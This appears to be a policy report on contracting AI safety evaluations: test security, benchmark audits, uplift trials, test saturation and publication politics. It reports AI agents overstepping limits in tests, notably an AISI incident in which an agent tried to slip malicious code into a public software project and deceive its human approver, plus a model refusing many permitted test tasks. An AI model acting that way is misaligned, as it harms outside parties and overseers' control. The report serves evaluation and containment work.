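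Enclaves probably suit question sets better than agent tasks. Agent tasks need tools and a simulated network, and the record of each step is often more useful than the score.

NIST launched a simpler system in July 2026, in which both sides trust NIST. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits its own dataset and tasks and learns how leading models perform on them. A model provider submits a model and learns how it performs in several subjects and compares with other models, but does not get the data. All participants must accept the programme's rules. The first tests are for models that work with both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

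It is unclear from the public description whether a developer hands over the model itself or lets NIST send questions to the developer's servers. In the second case, the secrecy of the questions depends largely on the developer keeping its promise.

| | Public interface | NIST's platform | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer sees | Questions and answers, if it logs them | Its model's results and how they compare | The agreed scores |
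| What the test's author sees | Questions, answers and scores | Its own questions and the models' results on them | Its own questions and the agreed scores |
| What the operator of the test sees | The same as the author, if the author runs it | The questions and results, and possibly the model | Encrypted files |
| Whom the author has to trust | The developer | NIST, and possibly the developer | The maker of the enclave and whoever checked the code |

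### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Testing an AI agent can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article, written by an executive at a security company, puts the real number above 80 and estimates that about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

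Some of Anthropic's cases involved an outside evaluation partner. Anthropic's models were told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic disclosed the incidents and mainly blamed failures in the testing software and in operations. TechRadar does not explain which company was responsible for checking the connection. A commissioner should specify this in its own contract, because each side can easily assume that the other has done the check.

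AISI was testing alone, so a misunderstanding with a partner could not have played a part. In late July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

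Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem occurred in

Mythos 5: 9 ÷ 43 runs = 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 ÷ 35 runs = 3%.

These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, so the runs were not independent.

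AISI was responsible for the set-up. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the need for this had not been clear. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as the models improved.

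AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The agents had been active since 25 July, undetected because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. AISI informed GitHub, the website where most of this happened, and contacted others affected. It plans an independent review by METR. Because METR gets some of its funding through AISI, the terms of the review should let METR publish without AISI's approval.

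The disclosure was unusually thorough. But AISI describes the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which is too generous, because the test was meant to compare two practice networks and the people the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part.

Even rare behaviour becomes likely over a long series of tests. If an agent went out of bounds in only one run in 100, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident in 122 runs would be

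1 − 0.99¹²² = 71%.

### What the US agencies ask of testers

In October 2026 NIST's AI centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. It also covers near-misses.

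The agencies ask testers to give an agent only the access it needs, tell it clearly what is out of bounds, and use computers that they discard after one test. Where possible, the agent should be able to reach only approved websites, through a monitored gateway. Testers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and test their controls before relying on them. They should also run drills and give outsiders a way to report problems.

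The Vanguard USA summarises the agencies' advice for later stages. Testers should have a policy for shutting agents down, including when monitoring fails, and should preserve the evidence. They should check every layer of containment before restarting, and senior leaders should approve the risk. The agencies also ask testers to report incidents and near-misses to the government voluntarily, on top of any reports the law requires, and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible.

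A list of approved sites would have helped AISI, though perhaps less than it seems, because a sensible list might have included GitHub, where many programmers get their tools. AISI would also have needed a gateway that let agents download files but stopped them from posting anything.

The guidance is useful, but a supplier can ignore it unless the contract requires compliance. It also doesn't specify how a developer, a commissioner and a contractor should divide the work. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

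### Making containment a contractual duty

Until NIST does that work, each contract has to assign the jobs. One named person should be responsible for the test environment, and another should watch the runs and have the authority to stop them. Before the first run, somebody should try to reach the internet from inside the test machine and report the result to both sides. This takes a few minutes and should catch a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and its partner. A human or a weaker system should also confirm that the task can be solved within the rules.

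The contract needs a broader trigger for reporting than the American definition of a control incident. The agencies treat an action as "instructed" if it resulted from hidden instructions that an attacker planted, so it would not count as a control incident. That distinction may be useful for research, but it won't matter to the owner of a damaged website, and a supplier could argue about it for weeks. It is simpler to require a report whenever an agent contacts, or tries to contact, a system outside the agreed list, whatever the cause.

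Deadlines matter because developers have sometimes been slow to report breaches. TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one. A contract could require the supplier to stop the test within an hour of an alert, tell the commissioner the same day and tell affected outsiders within 72 hours. A bill in the US Senate would also require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

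Secrecy clauses can hinder an investigation. A supplier that has promised the developer to delete a model's answers after each test may destroy the only record of what the agent did. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop stressed that responders need access to useful evidence. The contract should therefore suspend every duty to delete as soon as an incident occurs, and the developer must agree to this beforehand.

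Finally, it seems fairest for whoever chose a risk to pay for any damage it causes. If the commissioner insists on open internet access for a realistic test, it should cover the supplier against resulting claims. If the supplier connects a machine that the contract said should be offline, the supplier should pay, up to a limit its insurance can meet. A ten-person charity that accepts unlimited liability can't really protect anyone, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a serious incident.

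### Terms to settle before testing starts

| Term | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|
| Written permission from the developer that covers suppliers | The developer cuts off access because a contractor used the model |
| Record of model version, settings and safeguards | The developer claims that the supplier tested the wrong model |
| One keeper of the held-out set, with a log of who opens it | Questions leak and nobody can tell from where |
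| Ban on reusing questions, drafts and close copies | The supplier sells similar questions to a developer as training data |
| Commissioner owns the questions and can pass on the software | The original supplier charges a high price for every repair |
| Named contacts and a time limit for hazardous findings | The supplier publishes too early, or the developer delays for ever |
| Fixed period for the developer to correct facts | The developer stops a report by not replying |
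| List of what is confidential, with scores excluded | The developer claims that the results belong to it |
| Supplier's right to publish on a set date | The commissioner shelves a report it dislikes |
| Limit on the number of runs for each model | A developer tunes its model to a secret test |
| Named person who checks the network before each series of runs | Each side thought the other had disconnected the machine |
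| Duty to report any contact outside the agreed list | The supplier argues that the event was not an "incident" |
| Deadlines for stopping a test and telling those affected | Victims learn of a breach months later |
| Deletion stops when an incident occurs | The supplier destroys the evidence and blames its secrecy agreement |
| Whoever chooses a risk pays for it, up to an insured limit | Commissioner and supplier each refuse to compensate the victim |

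## Checking what was delivered and keeping it usable

A supplier can meet its deadlines and confidentiality terms and still deliver a test that produces the wrong scores, so the commissioner needs to check the work before making the final payment. The commissioner also needs a plan for when models become too good for the test.

### Checks to make before paying

The commissioner's staff should check that the test runs before paying an expert to review its tasks. They should install it from the written instructions, on a computer the supplier has never used, and run it twice with the same settings. The model's answers may vary between runs, but the simulated tools should give the same reply to the same command. Seah and colleagues found that some public datasets used a language model to imitate the tools, so the same command could get different replies. They wrote fixed tools by hand instead.

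Some runs will still crash, so the contract has to specify how to count them. Seah and colleagues marked a run "NA" if a technical failure made it impossible to judge. If an agent passes 40 of 50 tasks and five of the other ten runs crash, its pass rate is 80% if crashes count as failures and 89% if they are excluded.

Next, the commissioner should confirm that every task can be solved. The supplier can provide a solution script for each task, which staff can rerun whenever the software changes. But the script's author may have relied on something the instructions leave out, so someone who hasn't seen the solution should also attempt the task with only the information and tools that a model gets.

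Staff can check the scoring by running the marking program on answers whose correct marks they already know. These should include a correct answer in an unusual form, a plausible wrong answer and a blank one. If an AI model does the marking, people also need to mark a sample. The UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework, published in July 2025, for assessing how reliable such automatic graders are.

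Seah and colleagues counted a person and an AI grader as agreeing if both marked a run as failed, even for different reasons. That definition is fine for measuring a pass rate, but a commissioner that wants to know how agents fail should also compare the reasons.

The people who attempt the tasks can also provide a human baseline, which shows how well people do under the same conditions. NIST notes that many evaluations lack a relevant one. A model that scores 40% is close to specialist level if specialists score 45%, but far below it if they score 95%. The supplier should report how many people took part, what experience they had, how long they spent and how often they failed. Leaving out the failures would make the tasks look easier for people than they are.

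Checking that the questions are absent from models' training data is harder, because developers rarely disclose what that data contains. Staff can search the internet for distinctive phrases, and give a model the first half of a question to see whether it completes the rest word for word. Neither method proves that a question is new. The supplier should therefore promise in the contract that it wrote the questions for this job and tried them out only on models running on its own computers. Otherwise, it may have sent them to a developer while writing them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's testing programme avoids part of this problem by using exclusive data.

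The last check is whether the test measures the risk named in the contract. Smith reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks tells evaluators to state what they want to measure and how they will use the results before they choose a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid are only beginning to emerge, so a commissioner can't rely on a standard to confirm that a test is valid.

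The commissioner can check what an evaluation measures by asking a specialist who had no part in writing the tasks what ability each one tests. If the contract is about attacks on company networks and the specialist keeps answering "solving puzzles", the supplier has built the wrong test. The commissioner should do this with the first five or ten tasks, while the supplier can still change the rest.

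Even a relevant test covers only some of the tasks that could have been in it. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a NIST publication that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ and need different calculations. A commissioner usually cares about accuracy on the wider population, so the supplier should explain how it chose its questions and report a margin of error that reflects that choice.

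### What AISI found by reading the runs

A test can pass all these checks and still give misleading scores once real models take it. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. A transcript is a full record of what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. The newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

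One model in these figures, which AISI called B4, had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, though the figures looked like steady progress. It sent apologies through the tool meant for submitting answers, and called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The scoring program recorded the refused attempts as failures, just as it would have if the model had tried and lacked the skill.

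AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve tasks it had not attempted. The possible effect is large. If a model succeeds in 21% of all its attempts but refuses 30% of them, its success rate when it tries is

21% ÷ 70% = 30%.

The model's true rate on the refused tasks would be the same if those tasks were no harder than the others. But a model may well refuse the most dangerous tasks, which could also be the hardest.

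Three other models stopped using their tools after a while and wrote long messages asking for help or saying the task was impossible. AISI had also set the reasoning models to think at length before acting, but two from the same developer hardly did so. A commissioner that saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect either problem.

AISI found most of this with simple methods. Counting messages exposed the refusals, because about 30% of B4's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. AISI also checked for very short successful runs, which could mean that the model had guessed the answer or that the scoring was broken, and found none. Staff read some failed attempts, searched for particular phrases and had another AI model look for signs of refusal.

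These methods sometimes gave different results. The AI scan found almost no refusals by B5, one of the newest models, but a phrase search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts. This is probably because the scan covered only some of the tasks and checked only the model's commentary, which was usually blank for B5. The discrepancy in AISI's own study supports its recommendation to check results by several methods.

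The AI scan cost about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement, or 33p each. Checking all 6,390 transcripts for one type would cost at most about £2,100, since many of the others were shorter, and this is cheap compared with writing the tasks. The contract should require the supplier to hand over its trial-run transcripts and a count of refusals, crashes and runs in which the model stopped using its tools.

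It should also define the headline score. AISI counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach that standard

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

of the time. Both numbers are useful, since an attacker may be able to try repeatedly, but a supplier shouldn't be able to choose between them after seeing the results.

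### Broken questions in well-known benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and a program runs tests to see whether it works. Developers hired by OpenAI screened the problems before the set's release in 2024. But when OpenAI audited 138 of them in 2026, it found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4%, or about 82, according to The Decoder and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

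It would be wrong to conclude that about 59% of the whole set, or 297 problems, is broken. OpenAI had deliberately audited problems that models often failed, and a model is much more likely to fail a problem if the test rejects correct answers. The audit supports only a minimum for the whole set:

82 ÷ 500 = 16%.

The other 362 problems may also contain faults. Tests that wrongly reject good solutions are probably less common there, because models often passed them. But OpenAI also found that leading models' training data had included some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the official solution can pass a test that rejects every other one. The opposite fault, a test that accepts a wrong solution, would mostly appear among problems that models seem to solve.

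In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, to address errors in 42% of the problems. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this percentage covers the whole benchmark, but it does not show how many of the errors would have changed a model's score. The corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest level, has 43 problems instead of 50, so to compare an old model fairly with a new one, both must be run on the same version.

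Skilled people wrote and checked both benchmarks, and developers around the world used them. A private test gets far less scrutiny after delivery, so its commissioner has more reason to look for errors beforehand. The commissioner should examine every task that all models fail, because that is the quickest way to find broken ones. It also needs to check a separate random sample if it wants to estimate how many faults the whole set contains.

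### How many tasks to inspect

If a share *d* of a large set of tasks is broken, the probability that a random sample of *n* tasks contains no broken ones is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If 10% of the tasks are broken, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains no broken tasks is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A commissioner that checks 30 randomly chosen tasks and finds no faults can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 10% are broken. To be as confident about a smaller fault rate, it needs a much larger sample.

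| Share of tasks broken | Sample needed to have a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every fault. If the inspector notices only 70% of them and 10% of the tasks are broken, there is an 11% chance that the inspector will find no faults in a sample of 30. Using an experienced inspector may help more than checking a larger sample.

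For a small set, the formula overstates the number of tasks to check, because each task inspected leaves fewer unseen. If five of the 50 agent tasks in the earlier example (10%) were broken, a sample of 22 would have just under a 5% chance of missing all five. If a specialist charges £600 a day and checks one task a day, checking 22 costs £13,200 and checking all 50 costs £30,000, compared with £240,000 to write them. For a test that will inform an important decision, paying to check all 50 seems worthwhile.

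A clause for the cheaper option might read:

> After delivery, the commissioner will choose 22 of the 50 tasks at random. A specialist who did not write them will attempt each one, and the commissioner will test the marking program on answers whose correct marks are already known. A task is faulty if its code fails, if neither the specialist nor the supplier can solve it with the instructions and tools given to a model, or if the program marks any of those answers wrongly. If the commissioner finds no faulty task, it will accept the batch. Otherwise the supplier will recheck all 50 tasks and repair any faults within 15 working days at its own cost, and the commissioner will draw a new sample. If that sample contains a faulty task, the commissioner may reject the batch and withhold the remaining payment.

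The commissioner has to choose the sample after delivery, because otherwise the supplier could take more care over the tasks it knew would be checked. The supplier also has to recheck the whole batch, since fixing only the faults found in the sample would leave any others in place.

This clause is strict, because a batch with a single broken task would fail the inspection 44% of the time (22 ÷ 50). That is tolerable when the first consequence is only a recheck, but a supplier will reasonably object if it could lose its fee immediately. For a large question set, the commissioner could check 46 questions and allow one fault. A set with 10% broken would still pass only about 5% of the time. A set with 2% broken would pass 77% of the time, compared with 55% if the commissioner checked 30 questions and allowed no faults.

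### Checking an uplift study

An uplift study produces a single comparison between groups of people, so the commissioner can't inspect a sample of tasks and send back the faulty ones. The commissioner has to do most of its checking before the study begins, because the volunteers will have left by the time it discovers a poor design.

A trial published in 2026 shows what to look for. Active Site, a research group, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps for recovering a virus from genetic material. Active Site reported that four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of steps.

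The group without AI is the control group, which shows what people could have achieved anyway. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group has better students. The right control depends on what ministers need to decide. If they want to know what AI adds to existing tools, the control group needs a normal search engine. Many search engines now include AI answers, so the supplier has to block or record these, and check that nobody in the control group uses a chatbot at home. If ministers want to know whether a new model adds to the danger from existing ones, the control group should get an older model.

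The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with AI. If AI doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, a study would need about 430 people per group to have that chance of noticing. With 76 per group, the rate would have to rise to about 20%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect among novices using those models, but it can't rule out a doubling.

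The choice of outcome causes much of this difficulty. Completing the whole sequence is the outcome closest to the real danger, but when almost everyone fails, researchers learn little from each participant. Results on individual steps are more informative. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. That 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it may be due to chance, but it is weak evidence of a benefit that the main result doesn't show.

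A supplier could exploit this by measuring 20 outcomes and reporting only the most striking. If AI had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The supplier should name the main outcome in a public or time-stamped plan before recruiting anyone. People who don't know which group a participant was in should judge the results. Payment should depend on following the plan and recruiting enough people, never on whether AI turned out to help.

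Records of what participants asked are almost as valuable as the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reread the trial's transcripts. The models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices did not fail only because they lacked hands-on experience. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

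The newer model's better advice makes the trial's result look out of date already, though it doesn't guarantee better laboratory work. Asking a new model the questions from an earlier trial is a cheap way to decide whether to repeat an expensive one. The contract should therefore require the supplier to deliver the transcripts with names removed, and to get participants' consent to share them before the study starts.

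NIST released draft guidance for such studies on 24 November 2026 and invited comments until 22 February, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term an executive order told US agencies to use, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. A contract signed before NIST finishes the guidance should set out the control group, sample size and outcome in full, because a clause that only requires "NIST best practice" would refer to a text that may still change.

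### Tests that wear out before the contract ends

When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the one remaining problem. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

The EU's contracts for safety tests run for three years. If a contractor took six months to write a test and models then mastered it as quickly as they mastered the Tier 4 mathematics problems, the test would stop being useful in month 20, with 16 months of the contract left. Mathematics may be an extreme case, because developers put great effort into it and computers can easily check many of the answers.

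But AISI's hacking tasks, which were private, seem to be following a similar path. The share that the best models solved at least once rose from between 14% and 28% in early 2024 to 55% by May 2025. A straight line through those figures reaches 100% between autumn 2026 and summer 2027. Progress might slow on the expert-level tasks, but a commissioner would be unwise to plan on it.

Saturation matters less if the commissioner has already learned what it needed from the test. Once a model passes every task in a good test of a dangerous skill, the commissioner knows that the model has the skill, and should probably spend its money on testing safeguards. The commissioner needs harder tasks if it still has to rank models, or if the skill becomes dangerous only well above the level that the old tasks measured.

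### What it costs to keep a test useful

A refresh clause commits the supplier to writing new tasks when models reach a certain score. The commissioner pays only if that happens, and the supplier can target weaknesses in the models available at that point. In the 50-task example, if harder tasks take twelve days each at £600 a day, twenty of them would cost £144,000 and take a team of five nearly ten weeks. The original contract has to set the price, because the supplier will have a strong bargaining position once the test is in use.

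A reserve is a group of harder tasks that the commissioner buys at the start and keeps unused. Twenty tasks would cost the same £144,000 but would be ready immediately, which matters if a worrying model appears with a week's notice. However, whoever writes the tasks has to guess what future models will find hard, and some of the money will be wasted if they guess badly. A broken task can look like a hard one, so a person also has to solve each reserve task.

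Maintenance at 40 days a year would cost £24,000, or £72,000 over three years. It doesn't make the tasks harder, but without it the test can stop working when another company changes a piece of software. The team that wrote the tasks can do this work fastest. The commissioner should still ask a different team to make one repair each year, to find out whether the instructions are good enough for a new supplier to take over.

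Some tests have no maximum score. A simulated network can grow from five machines to 50, or one model can attack while another defends. Such tests may stay useful for years but are difficult to design well. Adding machines may only repeat the same task, so that a model able to attack ten can attack 100 just as easily. Contests between models only rank them, so the results won't change if every model becomes more dangerous at the same rate.

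Open-ended tests can also be expensive to run. AISI let each attempt use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks could use 1.25 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of £4 per million tokens, that would cost £5,000 for each model, and tasks ten times as long would cost £50,000.

| Remedy | Cost in the 50-task example | Best used when | Main weakness |
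|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh clause | £144,000 for 20 tasks, if needed | The commissioner can wait ten weeks | New tasks arrive after the old ones have saturated |
| Harder reserve | £144,000 for 20 tasks, paid at the start | A result may be urgent | Authors may misjudge what will be hard |
| Maintenance | £24,000 a year | The test will run more than once | Does not raise the difficulty |
| No maximum score | High design cost, and perhaps £50,000 per model to run | The commissioner will track models for years | Scores may be hard to connect to real danger |

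For a three-year contract, a sensible combination would be maintenance throughout, ten reserve tasks, and a refresh clause for ten more. That would cost £216,000 if the commissioner used all of it, almost as much as the original 50 tasks. A commissioner that can't afford this might do better to buy 30 tasks at first and keep the rest of the money for later.

The contract should specify when the refresh begins, for example when any model passes 80% of the tasks in runs by the commissioner's own staff. A supplier that earns money from new tasks shouldn't decide when the old ones need replacing. The right threshold also depends on the quality of the original tasks. If 16% of them reject every correct answer, no model can score above 84% without cheating, so a 90% threshold would never trigger a refresh. The commissioner would still believe that models had room to improve after they had solved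 every solvable task.

When new tasks arrive, the commissioner's staff should run the old and new versions on the same few models before retiring the old version. This shows how much harder the new version is, so that nobody mistakes a drop in scores from 80% to 45% for a loss of ability. Staff should do this within weeks of delivery, because developers withdraw old models.

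## Publishing results and protecting the commissioner's independence

When the runs are finished, the commissioner has to decide how much to publish, given that it hopes to use the test again. This may be harder for a government than for a charity, because a government has its own reasons to prefer some results to others.

### How much to publish

| What the commissioner publishes | What outsiders can do with it | Main drawback |
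|---|---|---|
| The full test and the scores | Repeat the test and find its faults | Developers can train on the questions, and some questions may help criminals |
| Scores, settings and a few sample questions | Compare models and challenge the method | Faulty questions can stay hidden |
| A written summary | Learn the main conclusion | Nobody can tell whether the wording matches the results |
| Nothing | Very little | Mistakes and political interference can both go unnoticed |

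Wanting to reuse a test is a good reason to keep its questions secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the scores. Security is a better reason to withhold scores. If an evaluation finds that a model can break into a common type of server, criminals can learn from a public report which model to use before anyone has repaired the servers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for classified tests of models' hacking ability. It also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026).

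A collection of reports can also reveal more than any single one. The Pentagon office that tests American weapons took its public reports offline in 2026, and an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of the military's weaknesses from them (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

Secrecy also makes developers more willing to cooperate. Under the June order, they can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order subjects this access to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. A developer that expected a critical report in the week of its launch might not offer the model.

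The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't catch the commissioner's mistakes. They also lose information they could use. Budd, a Republican, argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISSI's work on Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Engadget that an opaque procedure makes it possible for an administration to block a model for political reasons, using security as a pretext (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*).

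Selective publication can mislead people more than silence does. Suppose an institute evaluates ten models and finds serious problems in four. If it publishes all six good results and only one of the bad ones, readers see problems in

1 ÷ 7 = 14%

of models instead of 40%, even though every published report is accurate. A commissioner can guard against this cheaply by publishing a list of every evaluation it starts, with a reason wherever it withholds the result. It may have to leave an unreleased model off the list until the launch, but the list itself reveals no questions and no hazards.

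For most evaluations, the option in the second row of the table seems best, with any dangerous details in a restricted annex. Publishing the whole test makes sense mainly when the commissioner is about to retire it.

### What AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office release

AISI publishes its software, much of its method and some of its results. It doesn't always name the models it tests. Its study of hacking transcripts used codes such as B4, so readers learned a lot about testing but couldn't compare products. Some of its findings on named models appear in the developers' own documents. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Publishing through developers gets findings to the public, but the developer can choose how to describe them.

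The AI Office keeps its newly commissioned tests private. It is unclear whether the Office will publish models' scores or use them only to supervise companies. It may not be able to keep every test question secret, because a developer facing a fine will want to see the evidence against it.

CAISI used to publish full reports on named models. NIST lists its evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and an earlier pre-release test it ran jointly with AISI. A report on another DeepSeek model followed in May 2026, a month before problems began with the centre's public work.

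### What stopped in Washington

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre, then still called CAISI, to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the centre was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. They also said White House officials had told it to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

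The halt had at least one exception. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the newspaper's report, NIST released the centre's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. In late November, NIST still listed the assessment as news on the centre's page.

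Other kinds of publication continued. NIST launched its separate testing programme on 27 July, as Kelley reported, and Scale published DualChem in October. NIST also helped issue the guidance on agent incidents in October and released draft guidance on uplift studies in November. Work on some guidance had begun before the halt. In May a NIST manager expected a draft on AI cybersecurity that summer, along with related guidance her team was writing with the centre, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

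None of these later publications is a government report on how a particular model performed. The guidance explains how to test or contain models, and Scale ran the tests for DualChem. Apart from the GLM-5.2 report, the centre seems to have stopped publishing its own reports on individual models. But the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 reports all covered Chinese models, and the centre had apparently published few reports on American models since its early joint work with AISI. The public may therefore have lost few regular reports on American models in June.

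The halt also lasted longer than the first explanation suggested. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August, but AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described publication as still stopped on 8 November. The framework itself had not been published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

By then the centre had gone through two directors. The first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, served for four days in April, Axios reported. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department said Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, and almost 16 weeks later the centre still had no permanent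 director.

The claim about the reporting line has the weakest support. Two unnamed former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP didn't identify. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre. AP also reported that Congress asked about the missing reports in August, but Budd had already asked the administration on 26 June to allow publication.

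### Political control or greater prominence?

Critics told AP that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. Others told AP that a closer connection to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

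Some evidence supports the second view. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it, but that the results had little influence on the decision. An evaluator's independence is of little use if decision-makers ignore its results. The administration has also asked for a much larger budget for the centre.

Officials could have halted the reports because of a fight among themselves rather than to protect AI companies. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, while other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI sided with the centre in this dispute, so officials are less likely to have stopped the reports as a favour to the company.

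In Britain, ministers moved AISI towards the centre of government in July 2026, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI has nevertheless kept publishing its work, including a detailed report on its own failure to contain AI agents that summer, so close links with a head of government evidently don't have to end publication. The British arrangement is public, so members of Parliament can ask about it, whereas an informal reporting line may leave no record of what officials asked staff to do.

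There is no public evidence that anyone changed any of CAISSI's findings. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't spot changes in reports they never see. The centre's reporting line could plausibly give it influence as well as expose it to interference. The halt in publishing is harder to defend, because the centre could brief the White House every week and still release unclassified summaries.

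### What a government stands to gain

Besides testing AI models, CAISI must, according to NIST, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and work to ensure US dominance of international standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Unlike a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses, a report that an American model is unsafe gives foreign regulators a reason to restrict American technology, so testing American models well can make it harder for CAISI to protect them from foreign regulation.

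Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer, because the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth. Moving it to the Department of War would replace one conflict of interest with another, since the military buys AI for its own use and is habitually secretive.

Civilian departments are customers too. A report of a serious fault in a developer's model would embarrass a ministry that has built the model into its tax service, though the ministry also has good reason to want to know about the fault. Buyers can also have political preferences. Engadget reports that Trump restricted federal purchases of AI systems he considered "woke". The officials who choose which models to buy should therefore not supervise the people who test them.

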